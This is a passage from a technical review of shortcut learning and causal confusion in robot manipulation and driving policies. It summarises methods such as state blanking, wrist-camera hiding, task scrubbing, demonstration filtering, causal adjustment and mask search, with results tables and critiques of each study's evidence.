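| Diffusion policy, U-Net | 65.1% | 1.6% | 50.5% |
| Diffusion policy, transformer | 52.7% | 0.9% | 45.0% |
| Diffusion policy, transformer with DINO image encoder | 68.6% | – | 68.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 96.5% | – |

Blanking the state badly degraded three policies, but retraining them without it recovered most or all of the loss. A policy's dependence on an input is therefore poor evidence that the task requires it. With a different image encoder, retraining without state lowered performance by 0.6 points instead of 7.7, which suggests that better visual features can replace the missing input. The π0.5 model, a successor to π0, hardly used its state. If Chen and colleagues did retrain their policy, its 70-point loss is far larger than any in this table.

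Removing body-position input seems to have little effect on large pretrained models in familiar conditions. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of π0.5 trained on 45 simulated kitchen tasks with the same data and actions. The version without body-position input succeeded in 54.6% of trials, and five versions that received the current body position in different ways succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7%. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

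Past positions helped more on tasks with several stages. Policies succeeded 28.4% of the time without state and 39.0% in the best version with the last eight states. Replacing those eight states with copies of the current one gave only 30.8%, so the sequence itself was useful. A policy may need the past states to tell which stage it has reached. Much longer histories lowered success, especially on tasks with knobs and switches.

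A decisive experiment would train a small and a large model with and without position input, using the same cameras, gripper-displacement actions and training data. Chen and colleagues have a version with 888 million active parameters that could serve as the large model. If removing position input reduced the large model's performance much less than the small model's, size would be the likely cause. Training the same model from pretrained and from random weights would test the effect of pretraining. Each version would need several training runs, plus trials with objects in new places, because a policy can score well on LIBERO's standard layouts by memorising movements.

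Hiding the robot's state in some training examples may work better than always or never hiding it. On 50 simulated two-arm tasks, *SLA* (2026) reports average success rates of 38.1% when the policy always received its state in training, 56.7% when it never did, and 79.2% when training hid the state in a random quarter of examples. The best share of examples to hide it in is uncertain, because success fell to 53.9% at one-half and rose to 61.9% at three-quarters. This uneven pattern may reflect chance differences between training runs.

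### Hiding the wrist camera while the gripper is closed

A camera can also provide a shortcut. If the arm always puts the cream cheese in the same bowl during demonstrations, a policy can predict the destination from a close-up of the cheese in the gripper. A policy that relies on this view will go to the bowl even when instructed to put the cheese on the stove.

*AC-VLA* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) hides the wrist-camera view during training whenever the arm is carrying or placing an object, so the policy has to find the destination from the external camera and the instruction. The wrist view stays available while the gripper is open, because the arm needs close-up detail to grasp. Once deployed, the policy receives both views throughout.

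The tests of π0.5 used LIBERO tasks that combine familiar objects and destinations in new ways. The full method also trains the policy on separate stages of each demonstration, such as picking up an object and placing it.

| Training | Familiar tasks | New spatial combinations | New goal combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| Wrist view hidden | 96.5% | 47.3% | 67.0% |
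| Separate stages added | 96.6% | 51.6% | 67.5% |
| Both | 96.7% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

On a real arm, the full method raised the success rate on new combinations from 35.0% to 82.5% but lowered it on familiar tasks from 93.7% to 88.7%. The real-arm test did not include hiding the wrist view alone, so how much that step contributed there is unknown.

Removing the wrist camera from π0.5 reduced success to between 0.1% and 2.9% on the four standard suites, which Peng and colleagues present as further evidence of the shortcut. Success would also fall if the arm needed the wrist view to grasp, or if the network had never received observations without it. The one-step policy still averaged 82.5% on the same suites without a wrist camera. Peng and colleagues do not specify whether they retrained π0.5 for this test, and the large difference would be easier to explain if they did not.

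The camera that misleads a policy depends on what changes between training and use. If the table moves, the overhead view can mislead the policy because it changes, while the wrist view stays familiar. The wrist view can mislead the policy when the destination changes, because the close-up of the object still matches the one seen with the old destination. Wrist cameras can also cause more ordinary problems. In *SEVO* (2026), adding one considerably reduced success on one robot, partly because the object filled the image as the gripper approached.

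### Scrubbing visual cues during training

Gerigk and colleagues keep every camera and change how the network learns from the images. Their method, task scrubbing, targets policies that identify the task from the viewpoint or background instead of the instruction. It adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the image features. Training adjusts the classifier to improve its predictions and adjusts the image features in the opposite direction, to make them worse. The total loss is

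L = L_action + w·L_task

where L_task is the classifier's error, w sets the strength of the method, and the sign of the gradient from L_task flips before it reaches the image features. The features that reveal the task keep changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more dependable guide.

The researchers used the mismatched tests described earlier. The shortcut rate is the share of these trials in which the robot follows the cue. Each entry below shows the result before and after scrubbing.

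| Model and cue | Success, mismatched | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, viewpoint in LIBERO | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, viewpoint in LIBERO | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π0, background in RoboTwin | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, background in RoboTwin | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| SmolVLA variant, cup colour and background on a real robot | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

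Scrubbing worked least well for π0.5. In the viewpoint test, one of its three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and success under familiar conditions fell by 21 points. π0 stopped using the viewpoint shortcut entirely but still failed 52% of the mismatched trials for other reasons.

The name overstates what the method removes. After training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, though this information had less influence on the actions.

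These results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model partly by how well the model did in mismatched trials. Someone who does not yet know which cue is misleading the robot could not run those trials, and Gerigk and colleagues say that choosing w from familiar conditions alone is an unsolved problem. Each experiment also involved only two tasks, and the real-robot result comes from a single training run.

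### Dangerous movements and contact

Most of these studies report only whether the arm completed its task, or which task it attempted. Evidence about unsafe behaviour comes mainly from individual observations.

The clearest evidence on position inputs comes from *When Absolute State Fails* (Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), which tested a robot that moves along two rails and stands up fallen bottles on the shelves of a mock convenience store. Average success was 2.5% for a policy given absolute rail positions, 37.5% for one given positions relative to the start of each attempt, and 20.0% for one given no rail positions. At unfamiliar positions, the policy with absolute positions made what the researchers call "dangerous movements", so they stopped its test and scored the remaining condition as zero. One image in the paper shows the robot's wrist hitting the shelf above.

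This supports removing absolute position for safety as well as for success, but the three versions also used different types of action, so the input may not explain the whole difference. The policy received readings from a force sensor on the robot, but the paper does not report how hard or how often the robot hit anything.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, made a real robot arm close its gripper too early, so that it missed a cup. With its state input, the π0 policy carried on to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. With that input set to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. In training, a closed gripper had always coincided with a successful grasp, much as the brake light had always coincided with braking.

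In normal use, however, blanking the state lowered success from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that the state contains information that vision cannot replace. Their test does not establish this, because they did not retrain the policy. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, retraining recovered much of the loss.

Removing the state can create hazards too. Zhao and colleagues report that when a two-arm robot needs only one arm, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera occasionally makes that arm move unexpectedly, but they do not give a rate. A policy that uses only cameras also has no other input if the images fail. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026), Shikada, Osamura and colleagues randomly blanked all images in 10% of a two-arm robot's planning steps, and successes fell from 14 to 2 out of 30 trials. After training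 that repeatedly hid whichever input the policy relied on most, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with the same interruptions, and its commands changed less abruptly when the images disappeared.

These studies did not count unintended contacts, and even 30 trials without one would be compatible with a true contact rate of up to 9.5%.

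## Retraining on changed data and training objectives

Researchers can weaken an input's link with the expert's action instead of deleting the input, so that a policy gains less by relying on it. The smallest change alters only the training data. Larger changes add terms to the loss or modules to the network.

### How collections of robot data create shortcuts

Xing and colleagues, who ran the viewpoint experiment described earlier, traced such shortcuts to the way researchers assemble large robot datasets. They examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot recordings. Pretrained image networks converted the first frame of each recording into a list of numbers, x. They then measured the diversity of a dataset as

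1 / E[exp(−t‖x − x′‖²)]

where x and x′ come from two randomly chosen recordings and t sets how similar two images must be to count as close. The result is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they become more varied. The same formula, applied to pairs from different datasets, measures the disparity between datasets.

OXE's datasets were far less diverse than common image collections. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Only 3.7% of pairs of OXE datasets shared any task instruction. In a simulator, three policies trained on OXE were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, but all three consistently picked up a coke can, a task found only in another.

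To explain this, the researchers consider two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common. Within each dataset, the task u and the viewpoint v vary independently. In the combined data,

2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where I(u, v) is the information that the viewpoint gives about the task, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. C is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies within the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the ratio is 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from, but that leaves four possible tasks, so the policy has to use the instruction to choose between them.

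A second proposition gives an upper bound on the ratio when the datasets overlap, and this bound is zero once both datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. The bound does not hold in general, because the proof assumes that if task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, they are also independent in the combined data. Suppose 90% of the recordings in one dataset are from viewpoint A and, independently, 90% show task C, and the same is true of viewpoint B and task D in the other dataset. Both datasets contain every combination, but in the combined data 82% of the recordings from viewpoint A show task C, and the ratio is 0.32. Adding a few recordings of each missing combination may therefore leave most of the shortcut in place.

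In controlled experiments on LIBERO, Xing and colleagues trained three policies to move a bowl to a plate, using two datasets with different starting positions for the bowl and different ranges of camera angles. They then swapped the angles. More variety within each dataset and smaller differences between the datasets both reduced shortcut use, and the policies stopped following the shortcut before they began to succeed at the task. The researchers chose camera angles near the point where behaviour changed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other data.

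More variety did not always help. One policy's success with swapped viewpoints fell to zero when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own, which meant that each viewpoint identified a single task.

### Bridging recordings and edited images

On a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues tried two ways to correct the training data from their viewpoint experiment. One added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. The other used an image-generation model to render each existing recording from the opposite viewpoint. Human reviewers scored every trial from 0 (no shortcut) to 1 (a clear shortcut).

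| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 20% |
| Third object added, both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Opposite viewpoints generated | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked even though the swapped combinations of the first two objects were still missing from training. Part of the gain may have come from the extra demonstrations, since no comparison added the same number from the original viewpoints. The gap between the two repairs is also uncertain because each condition had only ten trials.

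In another experiment, the researchers digitally swapped objects between scenes, which lowered the real arm's shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not report success rates with the original pairings or the number of unsafe events for any of these fixes, so any drop in success under familiar conditions and the effect on safety are unknown.

### Removing the demonstrations behind failures

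Both repairs require knowing which cue misleads the policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, avoid this by tracing failures back to individual demonstrations. They estimate how the policy's expected result J would change if training gave slightly more weight to one demonstration, ξ:

Ψ(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ)

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the policy's error on that demonstration. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights would shift, and ∇J describes how that shift would change J.

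Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how the physical world responds to the robot. The researchers estimate the influence from trial runs instead:

1. Run the trained policy, and score each success as 1 and each failure as −1.
2. For every action in those runs, estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely.
3. Multiply these estimates by the score of the run and average the totals over all runs.
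4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest results and retrain.

The method assigns a negative value to a demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions taken in failed runs. It can therefore find such a demonstration without a description of the shortcut cue.

In the bookshelf test, a real robot arm had to pull out a target book. It needed to pull horizontally if the book stood free and vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. When tested against a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, which then fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

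Agia and colleagues ranked the demonstrations using 25 trial runs and removed half of them, mainly horizontal pulls against a white background. Successes rose from 11 of 25 trials to 21 of 25 (84%). If the removal had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time. They do not count falling books separately, but these could explain at most the 14 failures before the removal and the 4 after it.

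Two other ways of selecting data did less well. A method that looks for states typical of failed runs appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause of failure, although the book was present in the failures without causing the wrong movement. A method that favours consistent demonstrations kept the horizontal pulls because they varied less, and it brought almost no improvement.

All the bookshelf trials used a white background, so they do not show whether the new policy became worse against the other colour. The method also depends on running the robot in conditions where the shortcut causes failures. If the trial runs had used only familiar combinations of book and background, the harmful demonstrations might have looked useful.

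Those conditions made a large difference in a second test, in which the arm had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations used sliding and the rest used lifting. After a hidden change in the bin's weight distribution made sliding unreliable, the original policy failed every trial. Retraining on the selected data raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

Filtering can also remove demonstrations that a policy needs. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, removing almost any demonstration lowered success. A simple lifting task, however, needed only about 15% of the data. The method does not determine how many demonstrations to remove.

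### Hiding the previous action inside the network

If nearly all ordinary recordings favour copying the expert's previous action, selecting among them may not help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) introduced an early remedy that changes the training objective. The policy still receives past observations, but it is trained to keep information about the expert's previous action out of its internal features.

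The policy consists of an encoder, which converts the observations into features e, and a decoder, which uses them to predict the current action aₜ. As in task scrubbing, training also adjusts the features to defeat an added network, in this case an adversary trained to predict the previous action aₜ₋₁.

The previous and current actions are usually the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of the information that predicts the current one. To prevent this, the adversary also receives the current action. Training then does not reward the encoder for removing information that the current action already provides.

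In the 100-frame stop, whenever the expert is driving, the expert was also driving one frame earlier, so the encoder has no further information to remove. When the expert is braking, the previous action was "drive" at frame 91 and "brake" in the other nine braking frames. The encoder has to remove the information that distinguishes these two cases, which a policy would need to copy its previous action at frame 91.

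The complete loss for the encoder and decoder is

L(decoder, aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(adversary, aₜ₋₁)

where each L is a prediction error and α sets the strength of the adversary's influence. The KL term limits the total information in the features, so that the network keeps only what it most needs.

The researchers tested this method on six simulated robots. They withheld the robots' velocities, so a policy needed two successive frames to estimate the robot's motion. The table shows the average reward in closed loop, where higher is better.

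| Robot | Current frame | Two frames | Two frames, dropout | Two frames, adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Training with the adversary earned more reward than ordinary cloning on all six robots, though every method remained far below the expert on Humanoid. Dropout on the earlier frame, similar to the remedy that helped PlanTF, lowered the reward on five of the six. Unlike PlanTF, which could drive well without its history, these robots needed the earlier frame to estimate velocity.

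On Hopper, adding the adversary without the KL term raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though it also raised the error in predicting the expert's held-out actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095. An adversary that did not receive the current action raised the error further, to 0.0146, which suggests that it removed more of the information the policy needed.

These tests changed nothing about the robots or their surroundings, so the policy's own actions were the only source of distribution shift. The results do not include a count of falls, although one walker trained by imitation fell because it kept its right knee straight. The method did not significantly improve performance on image-based tasks, and it works only if someone already suspects that the policy is using the previous action as a shortcut.

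### Separating the task from its appearance

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to camera images. Its method, DILL, trains a vision-language-action model to act on features that stay the same when the viewpoint, background, lighting or camera quality changes.

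Two video networks first learn from about 158,000 robot recordings and altered copies of them. The task network learns to give similar features to one clip shown in two different styles, such as from two viewpoints. The appearance network learns to give similar features to different clips in the same style. Both use the loss

−log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/τ)]

where zᵢ and zᵢ⁺ are the features of a matching pair, the sum runs over all candidate matches in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss separates them. A further term discourages correlation between the two networks' features. Zero correlation guarantees independence only if the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so the separation is approximate.

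The policy then learns to predict the task features of the next few moments, which Kim and colleagues call the lookahead. It also forms a description of the current scene, and training discourages any correlation between this description and the appearance features. Only the lookahead and the scene description reach the part of the network that chooses actions.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO. The training data showed five tasks only from the left and five only from the right. The last column gives the shortcut rate, as defined for task scrubbing.

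| Training | Familiar viewpoints | New middle viewpoint | Swapped viewpoints | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Altered recordings added | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Lookahead with ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without the separated scene description | 60% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without lookahead | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
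| Full DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Compared with adding altered recordings alone, full DILL raised success by 56 percentage points with swapped viewpoints but lowered it by 16 points with familiar ones. The lookahead does not appear necessary for removing the shortcut, because the version without it had the lowest shortcut rate. It mainly recovered some of the success lost in familiar conditions.

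The altered recordings did little by themselves, although generated viewpoints had worked well for Xing and colleagues. A likely reason is that they altered the recordings that contained the misleading link, while the ones here came from other datasets and the LIBERO demonstrations kept their one-sided viewpoints.

On a real robot arm, DILL raised the success rate with swapped viewpoints from 29.7% to 80.2% and lowered the shortcut rate from 47.2% to zero. On three other tasks in familiar conditions, DILL succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for ordinary behavior cloning. With moving backgrounds, shadows and clutter, which were absent from the altered recordings, the success rates were 82.0% for DILL and 64.0% for behavior cloning.

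DILL handled visual changes much better than changed instructions on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks. It averaged 69.1% across four kinds of visual change. OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of five published models, averaged 57.7%, although it scored higher than DILL on the original tasks (95.3% against 81.6%). When the instructions changed, DILL succeeded in only 2.9% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 70.5%. The comparison does not show whether DILL caused this weakness, because it includes no result on changed instructions for the same network trained by ordinary cloning.

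Like Gerigk and colleagues, Kim and colleagues raise the concern that a background may be irrelevant in one task but part of the scene layout in another. They did not report unintended contacts or other unsafe events.

### Backdoor adjustment

DILL depends on people listing the visual changes that should not matter. Causal adjustment aims to correct for a confounder, which is a factor that influences both the scene and the expert's action. If S is the scene information, Y the plan and z a possible value of the confounder, the backdoor adjustment formula is

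P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z)

Ordinary training learns P(Y | S), which weights each z by how often it occurs with S, whereas the adjustment weights each z by its overall frequency.

Suppose S means that the car ahead is braking, Y means that the expert brakes, and z is either a junction or open road. When the car ahead brakes, the expert brakes 90% of the time at junctions and 50% on open road. Junctions make up 20% of all driving but 80% of the moments when the car ahead brakes. Then

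P(Y | S) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

P(Y | do(S)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%

The second figure is the average effect of the other car's braking, without the extra weight on junctions. The formula is valid only if z accounts for every common cause of S and Y, and the data include each value of S in each context. Even then, a planner that can detect whether it is at a junction should use 90% there and 50% on open road, not 58%.

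### CausalVAD's dictionary of prototypes

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, apply this idea to VAD-tiny, a small version of the VAD planner. They cannot observe the confounder, so they use a dictionary of typical scene features in its place.

They run a trained VAD model over the whole training set and collect its internal features for objects, map elements and the movements of other road users. A clustering algorithm sorts these into 10, 3 and 6 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. The researchers then train a new planner from the start, with the prototypes fixed. Added modules compare the current features with the prototypes, estimate a misleading component and subtract it:

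S_clean = S − G × C

C is the combination of prototypes that best matches the current features, and G is a learned gate that controls how much to subtract. Similar modules adjust the scores used to classify objects and map elements. The training loss is the same as VAD's.

### Whether the prototypes capture the confounder

Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation and do not claim to prove that it recovers the causal effect. The approximation is loose because the formula weights each context by its overall frequency, P(z), while the modules weight each prototype by its similarity to the current scene. Similarity weighting is closer to P(z | S), the weighting that the adjustment is meant to replace.

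The subtraction does not follow from the formula either. The paper derives the adjusted prediction from the causal features plus the average effect of the context. It then assumes that an ordinary network produces this same sum. If so, the ordinary network already gives the adjusted prediction, and subtracting the context gives a different one.

The prototypes may represent causes as well as confounders. The researchers chose ten object prototypes because nuScenes has ten object categories. A group of pedestrian features might describe the pedestrians themselves or their usual surroundings. The learned gate could preserve what the planner needs, but the loss doesn't identify which features are causes. The dictionary also has no prototypes for the car's own motion and can't contain a driver's reasons for braking that never appear in the images.

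The experiments do not show whether CausalVAD's lower collision rate comes from relying less on shortcuts. With about half as many prototypes, its average open-loop collision rate was 0.15%, and with about twice as many it was 0.13%, compared with 0.11% for the chosen number and 0.44% for VAD-tiny. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on choosing the right number of prototypes. Changing the clustering algorithm also made almost no difference. Replacing the prototypes with random vectors would test whether the gain depends on them at all, but the paper's ablations do not include this test. CausalVAD also detected objects more accurately than VAD-tiny, which could improve its plans even if it relied on shortcuts just as much.

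### CausalVAD in open and closed loop

The nuScenes and NAVSIM results below are open-loop, and only the Bench2Drive results are closed-loop. The columns marked "speed 0" show results with the planner's speed input set to zero.

| Measure | VAD-tiny | VAD-tiny, speed 0 | CausalVAD | CausalVAD, speed 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes displacement error | 0.74 m | 6.94 m | 0.54 m | 4.80 m |
| nuScenes collision rate | 0.44% | 4.02% | 0.11% | 1.20% |
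| NAVSIM PDMS | 80.5 | 47.1 | 87.2 | 58.1 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.7 | 12.1 | 49.8 | 18.1 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 14.2% | 2.3% | 19.4% | 4.5% |

With the correct speed, CausalVAD did better on every measure. It also did relatively well on turns, which are rare in nuScenes. Its displacement error on turns was 0.69 metres, compared with 1.07 metres for VAD-tiny. On straight driving, the errors were 0.55 and 0.75 metres.

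Tang and colleagues interpret the results with false speeds as evidence that CausalVAD relies less on the car's own motion, but the table supports this only weakly. Setting the speed to zero multiplied displacement error by about nine for both VAD-tiny and CausalVAD. In closed loop, it lowered the driving score by 30.6 points for VAD-tiny and 31.8 for CausalVAD. AdaptiveAD, an earlier planner from some of the same researchers, also had better scores but nearly unchanged dependence on speed. The two planners differed more on nuScenes when given an impossible speed of 100 metres per second, which raised displacement error to 18.3 metres for VAD-tiny and 6.0 for CausalVAD.

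The researchers also argue that dropout discards useful speed information along with the shortcut, but they did not test a version of the planner trained with dropout.

There is even less evidence about closed-loop safety. The rise in success rate amounts to roughly 12 more of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, which could be due to chance. The seven-point gain in driving score is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs of one policy. The paper's only collision rates are from open-loop tests on nuScenes.

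## Retraining through interaction and rewards

Most of the retraining methods above require someone to name the suspect cue or supply recordings in which the cue suggests the wrong action. A policy that acts during training can produce such cases itself. If it copies its previous action, its mistakes soon lead it into situations where repeating that action is wrong, and a reward or an expert's correction can then reveal the error.

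### Why recordings may not reveal the cause

A standard statistical test treats a variable as a cause of the expert's action if the variable still helps predict that action when the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues applied this test to MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The expert's action depends on two state variables, and they added the expert's previous action as a third input.

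| Input | Information about the expert's action | Information left once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

None of the three inputs counts as a cause under this test. The simulator calculates the current state exactly from the previous state and action, so the current state adds no information beyond those two. Anything that never changes during a run, such as a fixed destination, creates the same problem. Spencer and colleagues argue that recordings covering every combination of inputs would avoid the problem, but experts rarely produce such recordings.

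### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues instead let policies act. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Their method has four steps:

1. Add the previous action to the input without marking which part of the input contains it.
2. Represent each possible set of causes as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros that keeps some of the n inputs and blanks the rest.
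3. Train a single network, π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), to imitate the expert under randomly drawn masks. Here X ⊙ G is the masked input, and the network also receives the mask itself.
4. Try out different masks and keep the one that works best.

In the trial-run version of step 4, the policy completes a run with one mask and receives a total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and later runs more often use masks with higher predicted rewards.

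Suppose a driving policy has two inputs, the pedestrian and the dashboard light. It earns 10 points with only the pedestrian, 2 with both inputs, and 0 with only the light or with neither. Keeping the pedestrian raises the average reward by 6 points, and keeping the light lowers it by 4. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light.

The other version needs no reward. It collects states from trial runs, selects those where the masked policies disagree most, and asks the expert for the right action in each. It then chooses the mask whose policy agrees most closely with the expert.

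On MountainCar and Hopper, the true causes were identified through trial runs. After tens of runs, the policies performed nearly as well as policies trained without the previous action. GAIL, which trains a policy to produce runs that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to match this on Hopper. Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

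Trial runs also improved performance in all three Atari games, but expert queries did not help. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's reward. Dropout, the remedy used in *ChauffeurNet*, helped in only one game.

### Scaling and mixed features

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible masks. De Haan and colleagues compressed each Atari frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which gives about a billion masks for 30 numbers and a quadrillion for 50. The regression makes the search manageable by assuming that each input adds a fixed amount to the reward, so it estimates only 30 or 50 weights.

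The method also needs each input to represent a separate factor. If one input is the sum of the pedestrian and light signals and another is their difference, no mask can remove the light signal and keep the pedestrian signal. In a test on MountainCar, mixing the inputs with a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that the factors do not need to be separated. They prove that the function from the true causes to the expert's action is unique even when the inputs depend on one another. But a mask can only keep or drop a whole feature, so the proof does not help when a feature mixes a cause with a shortcut.

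One test of the mask search used a simulated two-arm robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes stood in fixed places during training and were absent in the test. Ordinary training succeeded in 23% of test trials and the mask search in 82%, compared with 89% and 96% when the six cubes were present. A randomly chosen mask achieved 48% in the test, so part of the gain came from training with masks rather than from the search.

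The image features contained 153,600 numbers, too many to search thoroughly. They came from a 15-by-20 grid of image regions, and the extra cubes never moved, so dropping features from a few regions may have been enough. A cue that moves around the image would be a harder test. Varying the number and positions of the extra cubes during training did slightly better, at 91%, but required new demonstrations.

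### Varying only the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither a reward nor expert queries. The method starts each expert demonstration from a random state and tests which features of the first observation could have influenced the expert. It keeps a feature if at least one starting-state variable is statistically related both to that feature and to an action within the next H steps, and it masks all other features.

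Suppose each demonstration starts at a random distance from a pedestrian. That distance affects both the camera image and the expert's braking, so the method keeps the pedestrian feature. The dashboard light in the first frame reflects a pedal press from before the demonstration, which does not depend on the random distance, so the method masks the light. This would not work one frame later, because the light would then reflect the expert's first action, which does depend on the distance.

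The method makes four assumptions:

- The causal relationships stay the same over time.
- The expert responds only to observations that reflect the underlying state.
- If an observation affects the expert, it does so within H steps.
- The probability distributions are sufficiently smooth.

Under these assumptions, and with unlimited demonstrations from starting states that cover the whole state space, the method almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. It is not guaranteed to mask every feature that doesn't influence the expert, so some shortcuts may remain. The method also keeps mixed cues such as a car's speed, because the expert uses them, and it cannot stop a policy from misusing them.

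Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A coloured mark in the image showed the previous action. On the cart task, masking did nearly as well as covering the mark by hand. It fell further short on the arm task, probably because the image features did not separate the mark cleanly from everything else.

Random starting states are easy to arrange in a simulator or for a robot arm on a clear table. On a road, they would include cars moving fast towards nearby pedestrians, and an expert would have to start demonstrations from those states.

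### How rewards penalise a shortcut

In the 100-frame stop, the copying policy's failure to brake is one error in 99 under cloning. With reinforcement learning, the reward can instead include a 1,000-point penalty for hitting the pedestrian, which outweighs everything else in the run. A policy that brakes in response to the pedestrian therefore receives a much higher total reward than one that copies.

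The policy has to try braking before rewards can reinforce it. Suppose it is still driving at frame 91 and switches action at random in 1% of frames. It then has about a 10% chance of braking at least once in the last ten frames. Runs in which it brakes may earn more reward, which reinforces braking.

Reinforcement learning penalises a shortcut only when using it lowers the reward in the training environment. It does not require removing the input, and the *DriveMLP* planner trained this way drove better with its ego state than without it. If a cue always accompanies a hazard in the simulator, using that cue can still earn reward, and the policy may keep relying on it.

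A poor reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) rewarded a driving policy only for keeping at least a metre from other road users and the road edge. A car that stands still in its lane can earn the maximum reward. Policies trained on this reward alone covered 71% to 78% of the distance that human drivers did.

A reward can create a new shortcut if the simulator is unrealistic. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to accelerate when another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind. In the simulator, the other vehicles repeat recorded movements and never brake for the car. The policy could therefore learn to speed up whenever a vehicle is close behind, although a real driver in that vehicle would usually slow down.

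Rules about pace may also have side effects. *Lao Siji* (2026) trained a driving policy in simulations reconstructed from real drives. In 31 of 35 at-fault front collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of that timing, by a median of two seconds. The paper lists the teacher's pace rule and a minimum speed as possible contributors but does not test either separately.

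### Early results on difficult driving scenes

Lu and colleagues combined their safety reward with cloning, using data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The cloning term favored policies that kept moving. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure means colliding or leaving the road during a ten-second run, and progress is measured relative to the human driver's.

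| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
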